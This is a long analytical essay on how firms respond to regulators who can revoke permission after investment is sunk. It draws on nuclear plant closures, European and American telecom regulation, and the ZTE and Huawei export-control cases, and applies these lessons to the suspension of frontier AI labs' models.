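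In the 1980s many commissions refused to let companies charge customers for part of the cost of new nuclear plants. Companies were finishing reactors that had cost several times their original budgets, and demand for electricity had grown more slowly than they had expected. Commissions usually said either that managers had wasted the money, which lawyers call imprudence, or that the plant was not "used and useful", meaning that customers did not need it.

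A company can avoid a charge of imprudence by managing its projects well, but it can do much less about a fall in demand. In 1989 the US Supreme Court upheld a 1982 Pennsylvania law that stopped two utilities from recovering what they had spent on four nuclear plants they later cancelled. The spending had been prudent at the time, and the state passed the law after the utilities had spent the money.

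It is hard to tell from a single refusal whether a commission is punishing bad management or taking advantage of a company that has sunk its costs, because a commission that wants lower prices can always look for signs of waste. The behaviour of other companies in the same state is more informative. Well-run companies have little reason to change their plans if they believe the commission punishes only waste, but all companies should invest less if they believe it will take whatever it can. The penalised company's own investment is weaker evidence of its beliefs, since it may cut back because it has lost money.

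The Shoreham plant on Long Island was an extreme case. In 1989 NRC staff were about to report that the $5.5 billion reactor was safe and ready for full power, according to the Los Angeles Times' *NRC Grants a 2nd Chance to Plant Shut for Napping*. But its owner was one step from selling it for $1 to New York State, which planned to dismantle it. In return, the company could raise its prices by up to 5% a year for ten years, or up to 63% in total. A safety licence was therefore worth little without the state's support. New York could at least compensate the company by letting it charge customers more, but the Commerce Department can't do that for an AI lab.

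### What a lack of commitment costs

The nuclear disputes concerned a few enormous projects. Lim and Yurukoglu (2018), in *Dynamic Natural Monopoly Regulation*, studied more routine spending on the local wires and equipment that deliver electricity to homes. This spending is closer to safety investment than building a new power station is, because better equipment reduces power cuts without giving the company much more to sell.

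In one model of utility regulation, a company decides how much to invest and how hard to work at running its network efficiently. The regulator sets the return on the company's capital but can't commit to future returns or directly observe the company's effort. The company may therefore do less than would be best for its customers. It may not invest because it fears a lower return later, and it may not work hard because customers will pay for much of the waste.

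Lim and Yurukoglu fitted the model to data on American utilities and used it to estimate how much more companies would invest if regulators could commit. They found that companies invested too little in preventing power cuts. An earlier version of *Dynamic Natural Monopoly Regulation* called the underinvestment due to time inconsistency "severe" and found that investment was a cost-effective way to improve reliability.

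Regulators in more conservative political environments allowed electricity companies higher returns, but those companies lost more electricity between the power station and the customer. Some loss is unavoidable because wires heat up, but good maintenance and management can reduce the total. The economists explain the pattern by supposing that conservative regulators give more weight to company profits, so companies trust them more and invest more, but face less pressure to run their networks well.

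Suppose a power company mistrusts a strict regulator, so it doesn't make an investment that would save customers $20 million a year and cost them $12 million a year. Under a friendlier regulator, the company would invest, leaving customers $8 million a year better off. But if it also became careless and lost an extra 1% of the $500 million of electricity its customers use each year, that would cost them $5 million. An extra 2% would cost them $10 million, and they would have been better off with the strict regulator.

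AI officials who favoured the labs might likewise not press hard for work they can't observe, and might be slower to withdraw a dangerous model. But Lim and Yurukoglu's estimates of what commitment would achieve depend on their economic model, and nobody has observed the same utilities under regulators who could fully bind themselves. Political environments also differ in ways other than how much regulators care about profits.

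### A safety regulator without a threshold

A nuclear operator must satisfy the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) as well as its state commission. The Atomic Energy Act lets the NRC close a plant that poses an undue risk to public health and safety. In August 1987 Congress's auditor, the General Accounting Office (GAO), reported in *Nuclear Regulation* that the agency had no guidelines for deciding when a plant had reached that point. The NRC had closed five operating plants in 25 years, and its decisions looked inconsistent to GAO. In 1979, for example, it ordered four plants to close while it checked whether they could withstand earthquakes. It later had similar concerns about other plants but left them running.

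The five commissioners could not agree on what "undue risk" meant. When a House subcommittee asked them in May 1986, James Asselstine said the agency should have closed the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio before a series of equipment failures stopped it in June 1985. Lando Zech said he knew of no incident at any plant in 1985 that amounted to undue risk, and Thomas Roberts gave no answer. The agency's director of research defended case-by-case decisions, arguing that no "cookbook" could cover plants with different designs, staff and licence conditions. GAO accepted this, but still wanted the agency to tell companies which kinds of problems could lead to closure.

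Companies had often known about serious problems for years without fixing them. In 1979 the NRC recommended a third backup pump for Davis-Besse, to supply water to its steam generator in an emergency. The company didn't agree to install the pump until 1984, and still hadn't installed it when the equipment failures happened. At Rancho Seco in California, NRC staff had been concerned about power losses in a control system for up to eight years, and had made 22 recommendations for Rancho Seco and other plants. The company didn't carry out most of them until after a power loss stopped the plant in December 1985.

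A rough calculation suggests why the threat of closure did so little. If an average of 50 plants were running during those 25 years, five closures would mean that each plant had a 0.4% chance of being closed in a given year. At that rate, a closure costing $250 million would have an expected cost of $1 million a year for an average company, so it would have little reason to spend more than that to avoid one. Badly run plants presumably faced a higher risk, but GAO examined five with long records of violations and found that the NRC had closed none of them.

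This count of formal orders probably understates the agency's influence. An NRC official told GAO that staff first talk to a company about a serious problem, then demand that it show why the NRC should not close the plant. Some companies had shut plants at that stage, but the NRC had not sent this demand to any of the five companies whose plants GAO examined.

Fines did not reliably bring lasting improvement at nuclear plants. Between 1981 and 1984, inspectors found more than 600 violations at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) assessed more than $400,000 in penalties, an average of less than $700 per violation. Pilgrim, in Massachusetts, improved in some areas after a fine in 1982 but then slipped back to a marginal rating. The NRC rated every plant at least every 18 months, but it let plants with poor ratings run for years without requiring an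 improvement programme. It had the records it needed to treat persistent offenders more harshly, as environmental regulators later did with polluters, but it rarely did so.

### What inspectors miss

GAO counted 12,170 violations at American nuclear plants between 1981 and 1986, most of them minor. Such counts depend on how many violations inspectors find as well as how many the plants commit. For example, a plant that commits 20 violations would look slightly better than one that commits 10 if inspectors found 40% of the first plant's violations (eight) and 90% of the second's (nine).

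Feinstein (1989), in *The Safety Regulation of U.S. Nuclear Power Plants*, used data from more than 1,000 NRC inspections to model how often violations occurred, allowing for violations that inspectors missed and violations that lasted from one inspection to the next. This let him study how detection rates varied between inspectors, rank plants by their tendency to break the rules, and examine whether undetected violations were related to abnormal events at the plants.

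Poor detection narrows the gap between a careless firm's chance of losing permission (q0) and a careful firm's (q1), even if officials punish every fault they find. If officials find only 30% of serious faults and withdraw permission for each one they find, a firm with such a fault has a 30% chance of losing permission.

The NRC had unusual resources for finding faults. It stationed at least one inspector at each of the country's 107 plants and used 162 inspection procedures. But inspectors checked only a sample of each plant's work, and 40% of them told GAO they did not have time to make sure plants followed the rules. One senior inspector said it was impossible to ensure compliance with every regulation and technical specification.

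### The closure of Peach Bottom

The NRC's most famous closure followed years of smaller penalties. On 10 June 1985 one of its inspectors saw a reactor operator apparently asleep at Peach Bottom, a Pennsylvania plant run by the Philadelphia Electric Company. The agency met with the company about it. A year later it criticised managers for concentrating on compliance instead of finding the causes of problems, proposed another fine and wrote to the company's chairman. In March 1987 it received a report that operators were sleeping on duty, and on 31 March it ordered the plant to close.

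The NRC concluded that 33 operators had slept or neglected their duties. On at least two occasions, three of the four people responsible for running the plant were asleep at the same time. The NRC's *Safety Evaluation Report on the Philadelphia Electric Company's Plan for Restart* (1988) says that managers at every level of the plant knew or should have known.

The closure cost the company about $250 million in plant modifications, replacement electricity and its share of a $1.25 million fine, the largest in the agency's history. The agency also said it would fine 33 current or former operators $500 to $1,000 each, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Nuclear Operators Slept on Job; Fine of $1.25 Million Proposed*. It had never fined individual operators before.

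GAO's second report covering Peach Bottom, *Nuclear Regulation* (1989), puts the company's civil penalties there from 1970 to 1987 at $485,000. The $250 million loss, spread over two years, is about $340,000 a day, so the company lost as much in about a day and a half of closure as it had paid in fines over 17 years.

In a plan sent to the NRC in August 1987, the company blamed poor leadership, a failure to train enough replacement operators, an outdated culture and slow reactions at headquarters. It promised more operators, better procedures and a change in attitudes. The NRC stopped reviewing the plan in October because the company had not explained how its actions would deal with those causes. The company had also not addressed its past failure to find and correct its own problems.

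The company then created a division devoted entirely to nuclear power, changed the plant's management and submitted a new plan linking each problem to a cause and a remedy. It also strengthened its internal inspections, and its board of directors had a committee to oversee nuclear operations. All the operators went through retraining, and the company replaced their high-backed chairs with less comfortable ones to discourage napping.

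Two years after the plant closed, the commissioners voted 3 to 0 to let it restart. Of the 39 operators then at the plant, 24 had been there when it closed. By March 1989 the company had greatly reduced a backlog of repairs that turned out to be larger than anyone had known.

The agency refused the company's first plan, which had a long list of visible improvements, and made the company change how managers noticed and reported problems. Such changes are much harder to check than whether a pump works. The agency could insist on them because it had inspectors inside the plant, published its reasons and had plenty of time. It succeeded, but it acted late, nearly two years after seeing an operator apparently asleep. It also had no criteria for what a company must do after a closure.

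Peach Bottom is also a single case, chosen here because its records are good. The company's changes give some reason to expect safer operation, but they don't show how much the risk of an accident fell. Other companies may have responded to the closure by watching their control rooms more carefully, or they may have changed very little if they thought the NRC had made an exception.

### Who pays when a reactor stops

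The cost of a closure matters less to a company that can pass it on. A reactor is cheap to run, so when it stops, its owner has to replace its output with more expensive electricity. If the state commission lets the owner charge customers for all of the difference, the owner has little to lose. Commissions did not always allow this. In August 1987, the Pennsylvania Public Utility Commission took up several matters arising from the closure of the Peach Bottom plant. In a 1989 case, one issue before the commission was whether to refuse 14.3 days of replacement power costs for one of the plant's reactors because of imprudent management.

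In the late 1990s and early 2000s, utilities transferred about half of American reactors to independent companies that sold electricity at market prices. This exposed the reactors' owners to much larger losses when a reactor shut down. A 1,000-megawatt reactor can produce 24,000 megawatt-hours a day. If the market price is $40 per megawatt-hour and running costs are $15, the owner loses $600,000 in profit for each day the reactor is closed.

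Some policymakers feared that the new owners would neglect safety to save money. Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, compared changes in safety at their reactors with changes at reactors that stayed under price regulation. This comparison removes the effect of industry-wide trends, such as new federal rules. She also adjusted for differences in reactor technology and size.

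She found that safety improved at the transferred reactors. They had fewer fires, fewer unplanned changes in power that pointed to a malfunction, and fewer serious enforcement actions. Their workers also received less radiation. The estimates are imprecise because such events are rare, but the pattern held when she varied the method. The agreement between several measures helps with Feinstein's problem. Enforcement actions might fall because inspectors had become less attentive, but a sudden change in a reactor's output is hard to miss.

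The reactors became safer while producing more electricity. Lucas Davis and Catherine Wolfram had found that generation rose by 10 percentage points after the same transfers, or more than 40 billion kilowatt-hours a year. More running time gives faults more chances to occur, so one might have expected more incidents.

In a summary of her paper, Hausman (2014) suggests that the new owners improved maintenance and management because incidents can lead to long closures, which had become very expensive for them. The transfers raised L, the loss in the earlier condition, while the NRC kept the same power to close unsafe plants. This is the most direct evidence from the electricity industry that a firm with more to lose from a closure takes more care.

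Hausman's explanation is a hypothesis that she did not test separately, and others are possible. New owners may have brought better managers, who would have made the reactors safer whatever a closure cost. Her measures also leave out the most important danger, a catastrophic accident, because such accidents are too rare to compare. She assumes that plants with fewer small incidents are less likely to have a large one.

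Hausman stresses that the result depends on a strong regulator. The law limits a company's liability for a nuclear disaster, so profit alone gives it too little reason to be careful. She also warns that an owner may skip repairs at a plant that is about to close permanently, because the owner has few future profits there to protect.

### Comparing a reactor with an AI model

Frontier labs are more like the independent reactor owners than the older utilities. No commission guarantees them a return, and they can't make customers pay for a suspended model, so they bear most of the loss. This should make the threat of revocation stronger. But they also have no guaranteed way to recover the cost of safety work that officials demand. A utility can ask its commission to add the cost of a required pump to customers' bills, while a lab may lose customers to a rival if it has to delay a model.

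Reactors and AI models differ even more in how long they last. A reactor's first licence runs for 40 years, but a leading AI model may earn most of its money in a few months, before a better one replaces it. Peach Bottom's two-year closure took 5% of a 40-year licence, while the 18-day suspension of Anthropic's models would take nearly 7% of the life of a model that sold for nine months. A short suspension can therefore be as serious for a lab as a long closure was for a utility.

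A model with a short life also soon reaches the stage that worried Hausman. If it earns the same amount every month for nine months, a permanent ban after six months costs the lab only a third of the model's revenue, and a ban after eight months only a ninth. The lab then has little reason to keep improving the model's safeguards, even though people still use it and it can still do harm. Tying the next release to the lab's record would help most at this stage.

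Fast replacement should also make a government more reluctant to exploit a lab's sunk costs, as in the repeated game. The fear that led utilities to underinvest in their wires may therefore be weaker for a filter that pays for itself within one model's life, but it could remain strong for data centres and long research programmes, which labs have to pay for over several generations of models.

The NRC could spend two years investigating Peach Bottom's management because the reactor would still be valuable when it reopened. Few AI models would be worth relaunching after two years off the market, so officials who want to change how a lab finds and reports its own problems will probably have to do so while its models are on sale.

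## What happened in telephone and broadband networks?

A telephone network, like a power station, costs a great deal to build, and its owner can't move it elsewhere if the government changes the terms. In the 1980s and 1990s, many countries sold their state telephone companies or opened them to competition. Economists can therefore compare how private companies invested under governments with different degrees of freedom to change the terms.

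### Why investors trusted some governments

Levy and Spiller (1994), in *The Institutional Foundations of Regulatory Commitment*, compared telephone regulation in Argentina, Chile, Jamaica, the Philippines and Britain to learn what stops officials from taking a company's investment by administrative means, for example by holding prices below cost after the company has laid its cables. Very different regulatory procedures worked well enough, provided that something restrained officials from acting arbitrarily. They concluded that private companies won't make long-term investments without that restraint.

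A regulator is restrained only if rules limit what it may decide, those rules are hard to change, and courts or other institutions enforce them. A price formula in a licence gives a company little protection if the next minister can rewrite it by decree, or if no judge will hear a complaint. The American system for AI models, with its unpublished criteria, private letters and slow lawsuits, is weak in all three respects.

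Levy and Spiller also found that a government in an unpromising setting can win investors' trust, but may need inflexible rules to do so. In some countries public ownership may be the only workable choice. Inflexible rules would probably do more harm in AI than in telephones, because a test for dangerous abilities goes out of date much faster than a price formula.

Investment in British telecommunications jumped even though investors had fairly modest protections. Britain had little experience of regulating private utilities and no constitutional protection against official discretion. Spiller and Vogelsang (1994), in *Regulation, Institutions, and Commitment in the British Telecommunications Sector*, attribute the investment to the British courts' tradition of upholding contracts, reinforced by several other weak safeguards. The regulator did tighten the cap on British Telecom's prices over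 the years, but Spiller and Vogelsang read this mostly as a response to growing competition and to the company's improving costs and demand. So a regulator can apparently change the terms without destroying trust if companies can see good reasons for the change.

They thought the arrangement could survive changes of officials, but not a lasting change of government. The party that privatised the company had governed Britain ever since, so this was still untested.

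### European regulators and the networks they opened

Restraints matter only if officials would otherwise take advantage of what companies have built. The best direct test of this is *Regulation and Investment in Network Industries* (Grajek and Röller, 2012). The European Union opened its telephone markets from 1998, and regulators began making the former monopolies, or incumbents, rent parts of their networks to new entrants at regulated prices. An entrant could wait to see whether customers wanted a service before renting the lines, which the incumbent had already paid for.

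Grajek and Röller used the accounts of more than 70 operators in 20 countries from 1997 to 2006. They measured investment by the yearly change in each company's land, buildings and equipment. To measure regulation, they averaged five yes-or-no indicators of whether the incumbent had to:

- keep separate accounts for its network
- rent out the whole line to a customer's home
- share a line so that an entrant could sell broadband over it
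- rent out only the last stretch of a line
- sell access to broadband lines that it had upgraded itself

The economists then estimated the long-run effect of a 0.5 rise in the index, roughly the average change in the older EU members between 1997 and 2002. Incumbents ended up with 47% less infrastructure and entrants together with 96% more, although the figure for entrants is statistically weak. Individual entrants tended to invest less, which suggests that easy access attracted more companies but encouraged them to rent networks instead of building their own.

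Because incumbents are much larger, Grajek and Röller put the net loss at €16.4 billion for the whole European Union, almost 23% of the infrastructure. This total is less reliable than it looks because they treated changes in logarithms as percentages, which is accurate only for small changes. An exact conversion still gives about 37% less infrastructure for incumbents and 161% more for entrants, but with the same averages the net loss is only about €3 billion.

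Grajek and Röller also found that regulators gave entrants easier access after incumbents had built more, but did not react when entrants built more. By their main estimate, an incumbent that doubled its network could expect the index to rise by about 0.11, more than a fifth of the change in the older EU members. The theory of time inconsistency predicts this behaviour. They also mention Robert Crandall's report of a similar pattern in the United States, in which regulators' access prices in 2002 tended to be lower where incumbents had spent more between 1996 and 1999.

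The size of the European response is uncertain. To separate cause from effect, the economists needed something that predicted an incumbent's investment without directly affecting regulation, but what they used predicted it only weakly. A simpler estimate that does not separate the two has the same direction but is about a fifth as large. Regulators may also have had an honest motive, since a bigger network gives an incumbent more power over its rivals and means consumers gain more from sharing.

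Deutsche Telekom, Germany's incumbent, paid for the research. Grajek and Röller disclosed at a 2011 seminar that the company had "initiated and supported" it. The funding doesn't make the results wrong, but few companies had more to gain from evidence that access rules discourage investment. Grajek and Röller also studied only investment, so their results can't show whether consumers lost more from smaller networks than they gained from lower prices.

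### Germany's promise to Deutsche Telekom

Deutsche Telekom asked the German government for a commitment on how it would regulate a planned faster broadband network, which would run fibre to street cabinets and use the existing copper wires for the last stretch. The company planned to spend about €3 billion in 50 cities by the end of 2007. But Converge Digest's *Deutsche Telekom Readies VDSL/Fiber* (2006) reported that the company would spend only about €500 million, in ten cities, until it knew how the network would be regulated. UPI's *Germany steps up broadband investment* (2006) reported that the company was building even in those ten cities "based on trust that the necessary political conditions will be introduced".

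Deutsche Telekom had risked a sixth of the money and kept its choice about the rest, roughly in line with real options theory. It was also bargaining. Peitz (2006) noted in *Regulating VDSL?* that the company said most of the investment depended on a "regulatory holiday". A company that wants an exemption has good reason to say this even if it would build without one.

Tech Monitor reported that the coalition government that took office in November 2005 had agreed to exempt the network for two to three years. Parliament then amended the telecommunications law, with effect from February 2007, so that "new markets" would in principle be exempt from access regulation. The regulator could step in only if leaving a market alone would hinder lasting competition, and it had to give particular attention to investment and innovation. Critics called the amendment "Lex Telekom", and some suspected the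 government of protecting its own shares in the company.

Even Deutsche Telekom did not fully trust the promise. The company warned in its *Form 20-F* for 2006, an annual report to American investors, that the regulator might treat its new television, internet and telephone package as an extension of an older service instead of a new market. It had launched the package at half the planned speed and without interactive features, which made that interpretation easier. It also wrote that the regulator had shown no sign of leaving emerging markets alone.

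The bigger threat came from the European Commission. Viviane Reding, the commissioner responsible, had already told the German economy minister that such an exemption would break EU law, as The Irish Times' *EC warns Germany over Deutsche Telekom* reported. The Commission began proceedings within days of the law's adoption.

Deutsche Telekom expanded the network anyway. In March 2007 it announced a faster rollout to 26 cities, according to Converge Digest's *EC Advances its Case Against Germany*. It reached 27 that year. The exemption may have encouraged this, since the company had previously committed to ten. But 27 is about half of the 50 originally planned, and these figures don't show how much of the shortfall came from legal doubt rather than weak demand or an overambitious plan.

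The European Court of Justice ruled against Germany in Case C-424/07 on 3 December 2009. EU law left independent national regulators to decide, market by market, whether to regulate and how to balance investment against competition. Germany argued that its law only structured the regulator's judgement in advance and gave companies legal certainty. The court replied that parliament could not exempt new markets as a rule or put investment ahead of the other aims. The promise was unlawful because it limited the regulator's discretion, which was also why it was valuable to Deutsche Telekom.

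The ruling probably did little immediate damage. In *EuGH*, a legal commentary on the case, Körber expected only small practical effects because Deutsche Telekom had already been negotiating with its rivals for months and had agreed to share parts of the network with some of them. He took this as a sign that companies can invest in new technology without a regulatory holiday. *Commission victorious in 'regulatory holiday' action brought against Germany*, in The In-House Lawyer, explains that the EU also amended its rules that month to make regulators consider the risk a network's builder had run when they granted others access to it. This protected investors less than the near-exemption they had lost, but it had the support of the higher authority.

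An AI lab should likewise ask who can undo a promise before spending money because of it. An assurance from the Commerce Department, for example, wouldn't bind the Pentagon. Even if the official who signed it honored it, Congress or the next president could override it, and a court could decide that the department had no power to give it.

### American rules on internet traffic

The United States has reversed its broadband rules more often than Germany did. In 2015 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) adopted strict "net neutrality" rules, which forbade internet providers to block or slow lawful traffic or to favour websites that paid them. To do so, it placed broadband under Title II of the Communications Act of 1934, the part of the law written for telephone companies. The FCC repealed the rules in December 2017 and restored them in 2024, each time after a change of president. In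 January 2025 a federal appeals court struck them down, ruling that the FCC lacked the authority to impose them.

Investment was central to the argument for repeal. Truth on the Market's *An Inconvenient Truth* (2023) quotes the FCC's conclusion that removing Title II was likely to increase investment. That conclusion rested mainly on two studies, one of them by Ford. Ford's review of the evidence, *Net Neutrality and Investment in the US* (2018), acknowledged that the size of the effect was highly controversial.

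Ford's *Net Neutrality, Reclassification and Investment* compared telecom investment with an estimate of what it would have been without the threat of Title II. The method, difference-in-differences, relies on a comparison group, as Hausman's study of reactors did. Investment averaged $126 billion a year between 2011 and 2015, which Ford estimated was $30 billion to $40 billion a year lower than it would have been without the threat. He measured the effect from when Title II entered the debate, years before the FCC adopted it, so most of the effect he reported came from the threat of the rule.

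Ford's result depends on whether his comparison is a good one. The Internet Association, a trade group for internet companies, objected in *An Empirical Investigation of the Impacts of Net Neutrality* that Ford had not controlled for influences such as interest rates, and called his comparison incoherent. In 2024 FCC staff reran his analysis with revised government data and reported that the result disappeared. The Phoenix Center, the research group where Ford works, disputed the staff's claim that the data revision alone explained the difference.

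*Net Neutrality*, a study of company accounts, used the same general method but found no effect. It tracked quarterly new capital spending by every telecom firm registered with the US securities regulator from 2009 to 2018. According to Slashdot's *Study Proves the FCC's Core Justification For Killing Net Neutrality Was False*, the full dataset had 8,577 companies, several hundred of them in telecoms, and neither the 2015 rules nor an earlier set from 2010 changed investment. The finer data are an advantage, but the study still needs a comparison group to show what telecom firms would otherwise have spent.

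Simple spending totals are less informative than either study. According to International Business Times' *Net Neutrality Debate*, Free Press, a group that supports the rules, counted a 48% rise in cable companies' spending on physical networks in the two years after the FCC adopted them. R Street Institute's *Net neutrality's effect on investment* explains the weakness of such totals with the example of an apple grower who buys five trees one year and eight the next. If she would have bought ten without a new regulation, the regulation reduced her purchases by two trees, even though she bought more than the year before.

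The repeated reversals create another difficulty. Suppose that a broadband network lasts indefinitely, the interest rate is 10%, and the rules reduce the network's yearly profit by 10% whenever they are in force. If companies expected whatever policy was in place to last forever, adopting the rules would cut the network's value by 10%. Suppose instead that companies expect the FCC to reverse itself at random, on average every four years. The table shows the network's value as a share of what it would be if the rules could never apply.

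| What companies expect | Rules not in force today | Rules in force today |
|---|---|---|
| Today's policy will last for ever | 100% | 90% |
| Policy will flip every four years on average | 95.8% | 94.2% |

Adopting the rules now lowers the network's value by less than two percentage points, because companies expect the FCC to repeal them before long. A drop that small is easy to miss among changes in interest rates, technology and demand. But the network has lost about 4% of its value even in years without the rules, because companies expect them to return. A study that compares spending before and after the vote can't detect this loss, since it is present in both periods.

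Studies would also find no effect if the rules had hardly mattered to the companies. The studies of Chinese tariffs could separate these explanations by comparing products and countries that faced different threats. American broadband companies all faced much the same rules at the same time, so economists could not make an equally good comparison. The studies that found no effect are therefore weak evidence that companies can ignore unstable rules.

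Researchers studying how revocation risk affects frontier labs will face the same problem. If labs have expected since June that officials might withdraw any strong model, their budgets may barely change when Commerce imposes or lifts a particular restriction, even if the risk has already affected their spending.

Telecom researchers also measured spending on networks, most of which companies build to earn money from customers. None measured whether the networks became safer or more secure. A lab's data centres are fairly similar to a telephone network, so the European evidence gives some reason to expect labs to spend less on them when officials can change the terms after the money is spent. Safety work differs because it can help a lab keep its licence, whereas building more lines made regulators more likely to open an incumbent's lines to rivals.

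## What did firms do when US export licences were withdrawn and restored?

Before the Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's models in June 2026, it had used export controls to cut off two Chinese telecoms companies, ZTE and Huawei, from American technology. It had also stopped the American chip designer Nvidia from selling one of its products in China. It later restored permission to ZTE and Nvidia, and it let Huawei's suppliers continue some business for 15 months under short-term licences. The government wanted to enforce sanctions or keep technology from China, not to make the companies' products safer, so these cases are better evidence of how firms react to a revocable permission than of whether the threat of losing it improves safety.

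### ZTE and the suspended ban

ZTE makes phones and network equipment with American chips and software. In March 2017 it admitted 380 violations of US export rules. Most were shipments to North Korea, but ZTE had also conspired to build networks in Iran with American equipment and had obstructed the investigation. It agreed to $1.19 billion in penalties and paid $892 million. The Commerce Department suspended the other $300 million and a ban on ZTE buying anything covered by US export rules, but could impose either within seven years if ZTE broke the rules again, lied to officials or failed to submit its audits.

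The ban stayed suspended for just over a year. ZTE had told the government in two letters that it had disciplined, or soon would discipline, 39 employees involved in the violations. In February 2018 Commerce asked for their pay records and other details. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Order Activating Suspended Denial Order Relating to Zhongxing Telecommunications Equipment Corporation*, ZTE sent the promised reprimands only about a month after the request, and all but one of these employees had received their 2016 bonuses. The bureau gave ZTE notice, considered its reply and activated the ban on 15 April.

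In its reply, ZTE asked why it would risk a ban that would "effectively destroy the Company" to avoid sending some letters and cutting some bonuses. The question is fair. If, for example, disciplining staff would have cost $1 million and breaking its promise to do so could cost $1 billion, keeping the promise would pay for itself if it lowered the chance of punishment by only 0.1 percentage points.

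The bureau answered that ZTE had behaved this way throughout. While under investigation, ZTE had set up a team to destroy evidence and threatened each member with a penalty of about $150,000 for talking. The bureau also reasoned that if paying $892 million had not made ZTE honest, paying another $300 million probably wouldn't either.

The threat was large enough to destroy ZTE, but it may have failed because the company thought nobody would check. The bureau learned the truth only by asking for the records. ZTE's managers may also have cared more about their colleagues' bonuses than about a risk that fell mostly on shareholders. The chief executive at the time had approved a 2011 memo on how to evade US controls, so the people responsible for discipline were themselves involved in the offence.

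On 9 May 2018, ZTE told investors that its major operating activities had ceased, although it still had enough cash (*Inside Information Announcement*, 2018). Four days later, President Trump announced that he and President Xi were working to get ZTE back into business because too many people in China were losing their jobs. He acted against the advice of law enforcement and intelligence officials, according to the law firm Thompson Hine (2018). In April, the U.S. Department of Commerce had insisted that the ban was unrelated to trade negotiations (*Secretary Ross Announces Activation of ZTE Denial Order*, 2018).

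ZTE signed a new settlement in June. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Superseding Settlement Agreement*, it had to:

- pay another $1 billion, and leave $400 million with an American bank for ten years, which Commerce could take if ZTE broke the terms
- replace its entire board and dismiss every manager at or above the level of senior vice president within 30 days
- pay for a compliance coordinator, chosen by Commerce and supported by at least six staff, with access to its records and employees
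- submit nine audit reports, and regular accounts of how much it spent on compliance

ZTE also accepted a new ten-year ban, suspended on similar conditions, and gave up its right to appeal if Commerce activated it. Commerce lifted the old ban on 13 July, after 89 days. ZTE reported a net loss of 6.98 billion yuan (about $1 billion) for 2018, which it attributed mainly to the penalty and the halt.

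Other companies could conclude from this that the worst outcome was negotiable, because the government had found it hard to keep up a ban that threatened to destroy a large employer during trade talks. But the settlement affected ZTE's managers personally, which the 2017 fines had not, so an executive who expected the president to rescue the company would still have had reason to worry about keeping his job.

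### How well ZTE behaved afterwards

The fullest account of ZTE's later conduct comes from Ed Kinkeade, the federal judge who supervised its criminal probation and appointed his own monitor. In *United States of America v. ZTE Corporation* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Texas, 2022), he wrote that ZTE's new leaders had inherited a company with virtually no compliance programme. Cooperation with the monitor improved after the 2018 penalties, and by 2022 ZTE had compliance programmes in the parent company and every subsidiary it controlled, though he questioned how effective they were.

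The improvement didn't last. In March 2021 a grand jury indicted the director of ZTE's New Jersey laboratory for conspiracy to commit visa fraud. ZTE did not tell the court, and around the same time it began to cooperate less with the monitor. The monitor also reported that ZTE had failed to correct improper exports and that the computer systems meant to prevent them were untested or flawed. Kinkeade found the visa fraud allegation true and said ZTE had complied "sometimes", but he let the probation end without further punishment.

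ZTE's change of management was less complete than it looked. The outgoing executives had picked their own successors, and the monitor reported that many of those replaced were still involved in ZTE's subsidiaries and affiliates in 2022. The payments behind the visa scheme continued into 2019, months after the dismissals. Commerce could easily check that ZTE had replaced its executives, but it was much harder to tell whether the company's conduct had changed.

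Judge Kinkeade thought that a company which had already received the maximum fine and the maximum probation had little reason to obey, and said he had seen a "cavalier attitude" in ZTE's final year under his supervision. This resembles the last round of a repeated game, except that Commerce's suspended ban still had six years to run. ZTE may have doubted that Commerce would shut it down again over lapses of this size, particularly since the court's monitor, not Commerce's own coordinator, had found them. Kinkeade gave the monitor much of the credit for ZTE's progress and thought the company would not have got far otherwise. ZTE faced a severe threat both before and after 2018, and the biggest change was that outsiders were now checking its compliance from inside the company.

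ZTE still faces the threat of a renewed ban. Reuters' *China's ZTE may pay more than $1 billion to the US* (2025) cited a source saying Commerce was reviewing whether ZTE had violated the 2018 agreement. The review covered the same facts as a Justice Department investigation into alleged bribery abroad, most recently in 2018. Without a settlement, Commerce could restore the ban on ZTE, which still bought chips from Qualcomm, Intel and AMD.

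ZTE has meanwhile kept spending on visible compliance. In *首席出口管制合规官致业务合作伙伴的季度通讯稿* (2026), a quarterly letter to business partners, ZTE's chief export compliance officer describes revised manuals, meetings with executives at international banks and a search for warning signs in the company's own business. ZTE also sells its compliance software to other Chinese firms, including a sportswear maker. The letter is ZTE's own publicity and doesn't show how often the company still breaks the rules, but it suggests that a ten-year threat can lead a firm to build a compliance department that outlasts the original crisis.

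Satisfying the Commerce Department did not protect ZTE from other US agencies. In June 2026 the Federal Communications Commission moved to extend an import ban to older ZTE and Huawei equipment (Deng, 2026, *US agency to extend ban on Chinese telecoms tech*).

### Huawei's stockpile

Commerce put Huawei, the world's largest maker of telecoms equipment, on its Entity List on 16 May 2019. Suppliers then needed a licence to sell it almost anything covered by US export rules. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Huawei Non-U.S. Affiliates to the Entity List* (2020), officials may list a company if they have reasonable cause to believe that it poses a significant risk to national security or foreign policy. A committee drawn from several departments can add a company by majority vote but must be unanimous to remove one. Huawei therefore had no set conditions to meet,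 and any one department could block its removal.

The Commerce Department issued a temporary licence that let some existing business with Huawei continue, such as support for networks already in use. It extended the licence repeatedly, often by about 90 days at a time, then let it lapse in August 2020. The licence was meant to give Huawei's customers and partners time to find other suppliers, so Huawei could not treat the renewals as a sign that good behaviour would win back its permission.

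Some companies that commented on the temporary licence warned that phones would be easier to attack if they stopped receiving security updates, and millions of people already owned these phones. Commerce accepted the point and kept a narrow permission for cybersecurity work after the licence ended. Withdrawing permission for a product can make the copies already in use more dangerous if it also stops the maker from repairing them.

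Huawei had started to protect itself before the listing. CnTechPost's *Huawei has stockpiled US chips for 2 years' use including Intel CPU* (2020) reports that Huawei began stockpiling chips at the end of 2018, soon after its finance chief, Meng Wanzhou, was arrested in Canada. Huawei had also seen what happened to ZTE in 2018 (Caixin Global, 2020). During 2019 the value of its parts inventory rose by 73.4%, to 167.4 billion yuan (about $23.5 billion). The increase, about 71 billion yuan, was more than the 62.7 billion yuan of net profit in Huawei's *2019 Annual Report*.

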